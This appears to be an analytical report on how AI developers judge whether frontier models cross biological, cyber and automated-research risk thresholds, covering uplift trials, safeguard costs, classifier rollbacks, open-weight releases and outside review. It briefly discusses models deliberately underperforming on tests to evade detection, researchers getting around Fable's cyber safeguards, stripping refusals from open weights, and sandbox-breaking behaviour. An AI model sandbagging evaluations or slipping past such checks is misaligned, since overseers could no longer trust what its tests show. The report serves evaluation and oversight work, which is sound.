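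Anthropic had already done something similar in another version of the test, which gave each model up to 24 hours and two million tokens, along with eight scored reports from an earlier model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. Some of the gain may have come from the reports rather than the extra time and tokens, but the standard version clearly did not show the best the model could do.

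The software around a model can affect its test results as much as its budget does. On one of Anthropic's AI research tests, Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental setup as with the standard one. Outsiders may find such improvements after a model's release, so a developer that tests with only its usual tools can't be sure how much it has missed.

Refusals can lower scores too. A model that declines a dangerous task may look incapable of it, although someone who got past its safety training could still use the ability. Anthropic found that refusals lowered the results of its CB-1 tests, red teaming and uplift trials on Mythos 5.1, so it took several of the scores from an earlier version without safety training. Even that version occasionally refused dangerous biology tasks or performed poorly on them, though Anthropic did not think this affected its conclusions.

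The hardest error to detect occurs when a model recognizes a test and deliberately does badly. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another Claude model look for signs of this in 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests, and researchers checked the suspicious ones. They found no explicit cases, but Anthropic acknowledged that it could easily miss subtle underperformance that the model did not mention in its reasoning. If a model scores above the line, the developer knows that any deliberate underperformance failed to keep it below.

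### How Anthropic cleared Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it was already using ASL-3 safeguards, so the main question was whether the model had reached either of the next two thresholds. CBRN-4 concerns help to state weapons programs, and AI R&D-4 concerns fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 scored over the line on most of the automated tests Anthropic used to rule out these capabilities.

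In biology, Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to pass the rule-out line on all six computational tasks. Opus 4 was clearly below it on four. Opus 4.6 also beat human experts on a broader computational biology test. It scored 60% on questions about creative biology, while biologists with doctorates had scored 14% on a subset. Anthropic wrote that its automated tests for CBRN-4 were "largely saturated" and no longer helped rule out the threshold.

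Anthropic turned to human trials instead. In one uplift trial, 20 molecular biologists with PhDs had up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on novel biological workflows. Those with the model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet. Before the trial, Anthropic had said it would look for a significant difference between the groups and at least some participants who fully succeeded. Expert graders did not broadly consider any plan highly creative or likely to succeed, and Opus 4.6 helped no more than Opus 4.5.

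In a second trial, people with doctoral-level expertise wrote a detailed laboratory plan, and graders counted its critical failures out of a possible 18. Plans written with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic had previously treated fewer than 4.5 as an important warning, but it lowered that figure to 1.8 after consulting experts. The Opus 4.6 average was above both figures, so the change did not affect this decision. It could easily matter for a later model, since a plan can now be much better before Anthropic counts it as a warning.

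The trial is also hard to compare with earlier ones because Anthropic gave each set of participants a different amount of time:

| Model | Time allowed | Average critical failures (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 |

Anthropic cited the result as a sign that Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, but acknowledged that the time allowed might explain some of the difference. The more days users had, the fewer failures there were. The difference could be because Opus 4.6 was less helpful, or only because its users had one day less to find their mistakes.

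More than a dozen experts also red teamed the model. They found it useful for summarizing research and producing many ideas quickly, but not for consistently finding new ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it for a week, but Anthropic did not publish the findings. Anthropic judged the model to be below CBRN-4 but acknowledged that it still had "a substantial degree of uncertainty" about this.

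Human trials and red teaming took longer, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier version of the model. It relied on automated scores to argue that the earlier version was about as capable as the released one. This argument is weak where the automated tests are saturated, because two models can both get top scores and still differ in capability.

For AI research, the replacement was a survey of 16 employees. None concluded that Opus 4.6 could take over an entry-level researcher's job, even with the improvements to its tools that they expected soon. Five had initially given answers that suggested otherwise, including two who thought it could already do the job. Anthropic contacted all five and found that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. These explanations may well be true, but if the company questioned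 only the people who gave worrying answers, the check could only make the result more reassuring.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* observes that Anthropic based its finding on capability, and therefore its finding on risk, mainly on this survey. People who use a model every day know things about it that no short test would reveal. But they work for the company that wants to release it, and outsiders can't repeat the survey.

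Anthropic also disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix and analyze the model's own tests. The company saw no significant risk in this case, but warned that teams might come to accept changes to their tests that they did not fully understand.

### What happened when beginners went into the laboratory

The best check on automated scores is to test whether models with high scores help people do laboratory work. Few researchers have done this with a control group.

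*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no experience of laboratory biology tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, a task that takes about three days. Five could use OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Three people with the model succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one without it.

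With so few people, chance alone would produce a lead at least that large about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who were stuck. After a second attempt, four of the five people with the model had succeeded. The paper reports three out of five for the other group but describes only one additional success, which would make two. The researchers treated the study as a trial run. In an earlier version of the exercise, the model kept telling people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have.

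The trial by Hong and colleagues was 15 times as large and found no clear benefit on the core tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates on those tasks runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

Other results from the trial were more favorable to AI. In the task of keeping human cells alive and growing, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed conventional statistical significance. Of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across the last four tasks, 21 were reached by more people in the AI group than in the control group. Combining data from all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible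 range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the main result proved uninformative, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

This was much less help than people had expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues report forecasts of a 27% success rate with AI and 12% without it. Even the experts overestimated both what beginners could do alone and what AI would add.

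Models often gave participants wrong answers on a task that required analyzing DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because some skills are easier to copy from a video. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think less of its help, while those without it became more convinced that they were missing out.

The trial may also understate what the models could do. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the model. But those who used AI more did not do noticeably better on the cell task, so practice alone might not have changed the result.

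The benefit was much clearer in tasks done on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* covers the ten people without a science background and another 47 with scientific training and programming experience, but little or no experience with complex biology experiments. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be a ratio of odds. On the virology questions, beginners with AI scored 28%, compared with 22% for the experts. AI did not help on the long virology tasks, perhaps because the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper.

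| Study | Participants | Success with AI | Success without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues (laboratory, first attempt) | 10 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Hong and colleagues (laboratory, core tasks) | 153 | 4 of 77 | 5 of 76 |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (computers) | 57 | Just over 17% accuracy | About 5% accuracy |

The models alone often did better than the beginners using them. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49%, while people with access to AI scored 25%. An automated test therefore measures ability that many users can't fully draw on, even before they enter a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, draws the same contrast between the two kinds of study and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

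Together, these studies support the assumption that harmless models often score above the line on automated tests. Opus 4, one of the models in Hong and colleagues' trial, had scored above Anthropic's rule-in line on a long virology task a month before the trial began, yet the beginners gained no clear advantage. But one trial of models from mid-2025 can't show whether the true rate of false alarms is 60%, 40% or 90%, or how beginners would do with a model like Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's long virology tasks don't help answer the second question either, because Opus 4 and Mythos 5.1 got such similar scores on the first task.

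### Trials not run, unfinished and inconclusive

A company's reason for lacking a clear trial result affects what it may conclude. If nobody has run a trial of Model H, the chance that it is over CB-1 stays at 28%. The company can truthfully say that no trial has found a benefit to beginners, but this isn't reassuring, because no trial has ruled one out either. The company may rely on a trial of an older model only if it has good evidence that the new model is no better at the relevant work.

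METR suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the automated tests that companies run on each model in between. Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million, less than one well-known set of biology benchmarks, and including another model would have raised the cost only slightly. Finding people who can run such a trial is harder than funding it, since this one took a team of four more than a year. A company therefore has a reasonable excuse for not running its own trial of every model, but less excuse for not contributing to a shared one.

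An unfinished trial will produce a result on a known date, so it justifies a temporary decision. METR thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can tighten its safeguards when the result arrives. This does not apply if the company publishes the model's weights.

The company behind Model H should not assume that the trial will be negative, even though that is the more likely outcome in the example. It also should not look at the results early and stop if they are favorable. If investigators checked five times during a trial and stopped at the first significant difference, they would get a false alarm about 14% of the time instead of the usual 5%. They can plan an early look if they set a stricter standard for it before the trial starts.

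An inconclusive trial provides some evidence, and how much depends on its power, the chance that it would detect a real effect. Hong and colleagues got far fewer successes than they had planned for, and later calculated that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. Suppose Model H's trial were equally weak, with a 5% rate of false alarms. A positive result would still raise the chance that the model is over CB-1 from 28% to 74%, but a negative result would lower it only to 21%, compared with 8% for the stronger trial in the example.

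More participants would not resolve every inconclusive result. Anthropic also tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an online influence campaign, and the model scored in the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets. Repeating the test would fix neither problem, so the company needs a harder test or one with real people.

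After an inconclusive trial, a developer can still say how large the effect could plausibly be. Hong and colleagues could not rule out an effect, but they could say that AI probably did not make beginners more than 2.6 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. Whether a benefit of up to 2.6 times would put a model over CB-1 depends on what "significantly help" means, and the company behind Model H should have defined that numerically before the trial began.

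## What each kind of mistake costs

There is a 28% chance that Model H is over CB-1. Whether the company should add the CB-1 safeguards also depends on how much worse it is to leave out necessary safeguards than to add unnecessary ones. Adding them to a harmless model would block useful work for no benefit, while leaving them off a dangerous model might help someone start an epidemic.

### A rule for acting on a chance of danger

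Let C be the cost of the safeguards over a year, including the legitimate work they block. Let L be the loss they would prevent in that year if the model is over the threshold, and let p be the chance that it is. Assume for now that the safeguards work perfectly. The expected loss without them is p × L, so the company should apply them when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L.

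L is usually much smaller than the damage a catastrophe would do, because a capable attacker may never use a dangerous model, even if it has no safeguards. If the damage from a catastrophe were 10,000 times C, and the model without safeguards had a 1% chance of causing one during the year, L would be 100 times C.

If L is 5 times C, the bar is 20%, so Model H, at 28%, should have the safeguards. But a negative uplift trial would lower the chance to 8%, and the company could then remove them, so running the missing trial could change the decision. If L is 100 times C, the bar is 1%. The company should keep the safeguards even after a negative trial, so it doesn't need the result to decide whether to apply them.

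The rule also gives a rough value for the trial. Suppose L is 5 times C. A company that keeps the safeguards regardless of the trial's result pays C. A company that keeps them only after a positive result pays C about 30% of the time, and the other 70% of the time it has an 8% chance of losing 5 times C. Its average cost is 0.58 times C, so the trial saves about 42% of the cost of the safeguards. A trial with too few participants might save nothing. The weak trial in the earlier example left a 21% chance of danger after a negative result, which is still above the 20% threshold for keeping the safeguards.

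Real safeguards prevent only part of the loss. If they prevent a share e of it, the company should apply them when p is greater than C/(e × L). The less effective the safeguards are, the higher the chance of danger must be to justify them.

| L compared with C | Bar if safeguards prevent all of the loss | Bar if they prevent half | Can Model H's trial change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 20% | 40% | Yes, in both cases |
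| 20 times | 5% | 10% | Only if they prevent half |
| 100 times | 1% | 2% | No |

In the top row, safeguards that prevent half the loss are not worth applying to Model H at a 28% chance of danger. That doesn't justify releasing the model without them, because the company can also hold it back. Suppose that L is 1,000 times C, that the safeguards prevent 90% of the loss, and that holding the model back would cost 20 times C. Holding it back then costs 19 times C more than releasing it with safeguards, but avoids a remaining loss of 100 times C if the model is dangerous, so it is the better choice when the chance of danger is above 19%. At 28%, the company should wait for the trial and release the model with safeguards if the result is negative. No likely trial result would justify removing the safeguards.

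### What the rule leaves out

Nobody knows L, and reasonable estimates can differ by a factor of 100 or more. Two people who agree about every test result will disagree about Model H if one thinks L is 5 times C and the other thinks it is 500 times C. Much of the dispute over the burden of proof may come from these different estimates of L. If L is 100 times C, the developer needs to be at least 99% sure that the model is below the threshold before releasing it without safeguards, which is close to the view that danger must be ruled out. The developer needs to be only 50% sure if L is twice C, which is close to the view that danger must be shown.

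People also disagree about what to count. If safeguards slow the development of a drug, some patients may die who would have lived, and C has to include those deaths. They are hard to compare with the deaths of possible victims in an attack that will probably never happen. The rule also treats a 1% chance of losing 100 lives as equal to the certain loss of one. Many people would accept a larger certain loss to avoid a disaster from which a society might not recover.

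The rule adds up everyone's losses regardless of who bears them. Biologists who can't use a model bear much of C, while the victims of an epidemic may never have used the model or agreed to the risk. The company's own incentives also differ from the rule. Suppose L is 100 times C, and the company would bear the full cost of the safeguards but pay for only a hundredth of the damage. Its private bar is then 100%, so adding safeguards would never save it money.

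### What Fable 5's safeguards cost

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented example of the drawbacks of safeguards. Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026, with classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy its abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and Anthropic notified the user.

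Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough, because it had become more worried about well-funded attackers and its models had become better at real scientific work. It chose to have its classifiers cover most of biology and chemistry so that it could release Fable 5 quickly.

The safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate could be much higher for some groups of users. The average could be this low even if the safeguards nearly always affected biologists, as long as they almost never affected users such as accountants.

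The loss to biologists may have been large. Anthropic's protein designers used Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and they found strong candidates for nine of the 14 proteins they targeted. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, nearly half of the designs from Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, bound to their targets, while 10–15% is typical in the field. Anthropic chose these tasks and has a reason to advertise the results. But if the results are roughly representative, the safeguards kept a very useful tool from most of the people who could have used it.

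The classifiers also interfered with work outside the areas they were meant to protect. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, although they are the same model. Anthropic attributed the difference to tasks on which its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened", in a footnote quoted in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a much smaller gap on a test of scientific research tasks, with scores of 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2.

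Other drawbacks don't appear in benchmark scores. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the cyber safeguards. It also began keeping business customers' data from these models for 30 days to look for misuse. Some customers disliked this enough that Anthropic later developed an alternative.

### Why Anthropic loosened them

Users complained from the start. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash from AI researchers when they learned that Fable 5 would send some of their questions to an older model. According to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the excessive blocking became a running joke, and harmless requests stopped some users' sessions partway through a task.

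These complaints probably made the change more urgent, but Anthropic had expected them and had promised at launch to narrow the classifiers. It spent several weeks rewriting the rules that define what the biology classifier should block, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. The August update cut biology diversions by about 85%, which made the safeguards less disruptive to users. Anthropic did not claim to have new evidence that the model was less dangerous than it had thought.

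Virology and other professional biology research stayed blocked, even for scientists on the discounted plan described in Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*.

| Date (2026) | Change to Fable's safeguards | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| June | Launch with broad classifiers | Less capable model answers most biology and chemistry questions |
| July | New cyber classifier after researchers found a way around the old one | More interruptions to harmless programming work |
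| August | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology diversions |
| September | Narrower cyber classifier, and users may search source code for flaws | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per programming session |
| November | More precise classifiers in Fable 5.2 | About 40% fewer biology blocks and 60% fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5.1 |

Pogorelec (2026) reports the November figures in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* and notes that Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research. If the August and November reductions applied to the same mix of questions, biology blocks would have fallen to about 9% of their level at launch (0.15 × 0.60).

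More precise safeguards lower the bar in the cost rule. Suppose the bar for Model H is 20%, and an improved classifier cuts the cost of its safeguards by 85% while preventing the same loss. The bar then falls to 3%. A negative trial would leave an 8% chance of danger, so the company would still keep the safeguards. Anthropic's costs probably fell by less than 85%, because the questions it unblocked were mostly simple ones that Opus could also answer. The stronger model would have helped most with the professional research that stayed blocked.

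This calculation also assumes that the narrower classifier still catches the dangerous requests. Anthropic confirmed that its new biology classifier would still generally block harmful and ambiguous research, and it described the November safeguards as no weaker than the previous ones. A company that loosens its safeguards needs to retest how well they resist attack, because fewer complaints could also mean the classifier is missing more dangerous requests.

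The July change, by contrast, made the safeguards stricter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It had given Fable 5 a much wider safety margin than any earlier model. After Amazon researchers got the model to identify software flaws despite the safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked their method more than 99% of the time but also interrupted ordinary programming more often.

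### Choices between full release and no release

A company that can't yet clear a model has several ways to let some people use it, and each calls for different evidence.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations that defend computer systems or maintain critical software, through a program called Project Glasswing. It later added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. With vetted access like this, the developer needs less evidence that the model is harmless and more evidence about the users, including who they are, what they intend to do and whether they can keep their accounts secure.

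Vetting can change the result of the cost rule considerably. A few hundred known organizations probably include far fewer attackers than the general public, so L is smaller. The safeguards also hinder these users more, since they may block the work the users most need to do. If L falls from 100 times C to twice C, the bar rises from 1% to 50%. The company could then give Model H to vetted partners without its classifiers before the trial ends, but would still have to protect the model from theft.

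Vetting takes time and leaves people out. In June, Anthropic expected some biomedical researchers to get access within weeks. By August it had enrolled its first participants, and in September only American organizations were eligible. By November, life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through a verification program. A small university laboratory may find it harder to qualify than a large drug company, even if its research is just as valuable.

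Anthropic offers one model in two versions, Mythos for vetted users and Fable, with safeguards, for the public. It can release Fable without settling whether the underlying model is dangerous, but it has to show that Fable's safeguards work. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its cyber safeguards for more than 1,000 hours, and they found no universal jailbreak, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short test. Anthropic acknowledges that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough to develop that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely.

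Companies can also sell a restricted model's output without selling access to the model. Anthropic's Claude Security uses Mythos to look for flaws in a customer's code and suggest repairs. Any Anthropic enterprise customer can use it, including those not approved to use Mythos directly.

**Fallback to a weaker model.** When a classifier diverts a request to a weaker model, the user still gets an answer, so a fallback does less harm to the user than a refusal. The developer has to show that the classifier catches dangerous requests and that the weaker model is safe enough to answer them. The second may be easier to show, because the weaker model is often older and there has been more time to run slow human trials on it.

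But a fallback can introduce problems. In a system card passage that paddo quotes, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks behaved slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the weaker models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. A developer should therefore test the system its customers will use, including the fallback.

**Delay.** Waiting requires no evidence that the model is safe, but it is worthwhile only if something useful will happen in the meantime, such as the company finishing a trial that could change its decision or finishing its safeguards. Anthropic avoided delaying Fable 5 for unfinished safeguards by starting with a broad biology classifier.

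Withdrawing a model after release can be more disruptive than delaying it. Three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government learned of the Amazon researchers' method and imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it cut off everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks. Anthropic later found that many less capable models could identify the same software flaws, which suggests that the restriction prevented little harm, although the government had not had time to establish this when it acted. The episode also shows why a company should plan how to restrict some users without cutting off the rest.

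### Publishing a model's weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of these choices, because people can run their own copies without the developer's classifiers and train away the refusals. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* measured how much dangerous capability becomes available when safeguards are removed from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, and found that the amount increased with model size.

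The developer also can't recall the copies. If an uplift trial later shows the model is dangerous, or someone finds a better way to draw out its abilities, the developer can only warn people. L therefore has to include harm over all the years people might use the model.

Safeguards do little here, so the company has to weigh the danger of publishing the weights against the benefits, which can be substantial. Researchers can study the model directly, hospitals can run it without sending patients' records to another company, and users don't depend on the developer to keep it available.

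A missing trial is more valuable because publication is permanent. Suppose that publishing Model H's weights would bring a benefit B, and that the loss would be 2.5 times B if the model is over CB-1. Publishing now would then have a positive expected gain if the probability that the model is over CB-1 is below 40%. At 28%, the expected gain is 0.30 times B. If the company waits for the trial and publishes only after a negative result, its expected gain is 0.56 times B, less whatever people lose by waiting five weeks. Waiting is better unless those five weeks account for more than about a third of the total benefit. A company that hosts the model itself has less need to wait, since it can add safeguards when the result arrives.

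The evidence also has to cover what the model could do after other people modify it. OpenAI tried to test this before it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. It had postponed the release in July to run more safety tests, and its chief executive pointed out that nobody could take the weights back once they were public.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They retrained the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as they could make it, using biology tasks related to creating threats, with web browsing allowed, and cybersecurity hacking challenges. The retrained model did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its High threshold in both areas. It may have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models, but it did not greatly advance what such models could do. OpenAI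 took these results into account when it decided to release the model.

This is a much better test than checking whether the original model refuses dangerous requests, because an attacker would remove the refusals first. OpenAI also had more expertise and computing power than most attackers would. But scoring below o3 left only a small margin in biology, since OpenAI had described its models from that period as on the cusp of High. The tests also could not cover training methods not yet invented. A developer publishing a stronger model would need a wider margin, and preferably a human trial of the retrained version.

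Other companies have published weights with much less evidence. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, its technical report covered mathematics, programming and general knowledge but gave no results on biological or chemical weapons. Alibaba and Mistral also release weights, and neither had published biological tests when Ho and Berg looked. The companies may have run tests privately, but outsiders could not use the results to judge whether the releases were safe.

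These releases also raise the baseline that more careful companies use to judge their own models. OpenAI judged gpt-oss partly by how little dangerous capability it added beyond models that were already public, including some from developers that had published no danger tests.

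## Who has to be convinced

When OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, it designed the tests, judged the results and approved the release. METR reviewed the methods and made recommendations, but OpenAI made the final decision. Someone has to decide whether a developer has met its burden of proof, and at AI companies that person nearly always works for the developer.

### Who decides at each company

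At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether each Risk Report is adequate and what to do about the models it covers. Internal experts draft the report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it before the two executives decide. Under Anthropic's current policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the rules and proposes changes to them, which the board has to approve.

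Anthropic has some internal checks on these two people. It shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, and staff can report violations of the policy anonymously. Staff can take complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly. Its Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

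Google DeepMind is the vaguest of the three about who decides. A 2025 edition of its framework named three internal councils that might approve a response to an alert. The current edition does not identify who can block a release, as the GovAI reviewer complained.

| Company | Who reviews the evidence | Who decides | Formal check on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts and other staff | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role |
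| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | Board can reverse the decision |
| Google DeepMind | Internal testers, with outside experts when Google wants them | An internal body | Not specified |

These people may be honest and well informed, but they share their company's incentives. Directors are less involved in the launch than executives, but they usually learn about the evidence from the executives they are supposed to oversee.

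### What outsiders have been able to check

METR has done the most outside checking that the public can read about. Its *Updates* lists reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments since October 2025 and pre-release tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. METR also had a staff member attack Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Each exercise took three weeks and revealed new vulnerabilities.

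Outsiders have also disagreed with a company in public. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR updated its review in May to account for them. Anthropic had by then been selling the model in question for three months, so the review improved the argument for a decision that Anthropic had already made.

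On the August report, METR thought the models might already have crossed the threshold for automated research. According to Zinner, though, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not. This disagreement is healthier than one between a company and critics who have seen none of its data.

Outsiders have checked much less of the evidence on biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic gave outside testers a version of Mythos 5.1 similar to the final one to examine its autonomy, but it disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risk. The outside reviewers who had criticized Anthropic's small panel of experts also objected strongly to this.

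For major model releases, the reviewers asked for an outside assessor who could see all the non-public data behind the decision, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. As a precedent, they cited a report by the biosecurity group SecureBio on one of Anthropic's Risk Reports. The request seems modest, since the assessor would not have to repeat any of the tests.

Anthropic has since moved in this direction. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) lists SecureBio, METR and the consulting firm Accenture among its evaluators. METR's team received access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment. Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings from what they publish.

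### When Anthropic's external review rule applies

Anthropic's policy says that the company will "work toward" outside review of all its Risk Reports. It must obtain a full review only when two conditions hold:

- The report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the threshold for automated research.
- The public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right.

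The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each determine that the second condition holds. The trust can also request a review even if neither condition holds. Mowshowitz noted that the trust had not requested one for the August report when that report came out, and thought it should at least request one for the next report.

Neither condition is about weapons, so a model could cross CB-1 or CB-2 without triggering the rule. Anthropic would then not have to show its evidence on Model H to anyone outside the company. The rule requires outside review only for the danger that METR was already examining voluntarily.

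When the rule does apply, it is fairly demanding. Reviewers need experience with dangerous-capability tests, including the ways they mislead. The reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and individual reviewers can't have close personal relationships with Anthropic's staff. The trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers see nearly everything, comment on whether the public redactions are reasonable, and can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information.

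The outside reviewers have no vote. They receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust receive it, after the executives have approved it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. A damning review could therefore arrive more than a month after the decision. Anthropic wants to move toward finishing the outside review before the board and the trust complete theirs, and says it may require this later.

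It is unclear whether the rule applies now. The rule depends on a model crossing the threshold, but the November filing declared the threshold met without basing this on any current model. Zinner found that the filing also dropped an earlier statement that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. A narrow reading of the rule would let the company avoid a mandatory review until it names a particular model.

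That reading would be hard to defend. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic says it plans to have at least one "disinterested external party" review its Risk Reports once the threshold is met. This plan does not depend on how much Anthropic redacts. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027.

### What the law requires when evidence is incomplete

Laws could replace the company's judgment with someone else's, but most of them so far leave the decision where it was.

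The European Union comes closest to requiring developers to make a case for safety. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks to the public. The safety and security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the act.

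A company that signs must define measurable levels of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and explain which levels are acceptable and why. It may develop, release or use a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. This determination must include a safety margin in case tests failed to bring out the model's full ability, the model is improved after testing, or users get around its safeguards.

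An unfinished trial counts against the developer, because greater uncertainty calls for a wider safety margin. The company behind Model H could still release the model before the trial ends, but it would have to argue that its safeguards keep the risk acceptable even if the trial turns out badly, or that the rest of its evidence leaves a wide enough margin.

The company must put this argument in a report to the EU's AI Office, usually by the day of release. The report gives the company's reasons for proceeding, the size of the safety margin, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. For Model H, a positive trial is an obvious condition to list. Listing it would make it much harder for the company to explain the result away five weeks later.

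The code also requires independent outside evaluators in most cases. If a company searches properly and finds none who are qualified, it can release the model without them, but it has to allow for the extra uncertainty that the missing tests leave. This is a sensible answer to the shortage of experts.

The company chooses its own risk levels and margins, which is the weakness of this approach. It does not need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model. The office can challenge the company's reasoning afterward, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine developers under the act and to order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

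California's Senate Bill 53 requires less. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Releasing Model H before its uplift trial ended would not by itself break the law, unless the company's framework said it would wait, but announcing that the model had passed the trial could.

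This gives companies a reason to be vague. If a company promises in its framework to finish a trial before every major release, the state can enforce that promise. A promise to "consider all relevant evidence" creates hardly any enforceable duty. The law also doesn't automatically turn every voluntary promise into a legal duty. Anthropic says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it uses separate documents to meet requirements such as California's, so breaking the policy would not necessarily break the law.

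New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the law will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. An earlier version would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so someone outside the company would have had to decide what was unreasonable. Lawmakers dropped the ban from the final version.

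Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect on the same day, is similar but adds an audit requirement that the other two states lack. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An annual audit can find a classifier that was left off or a test result that went unreported, but it comes too late to stop a particular release. Auditors also need a clear rule to audit against. If a framework does not specify which results would clear a model, they may be able to confirm only that the required people met.

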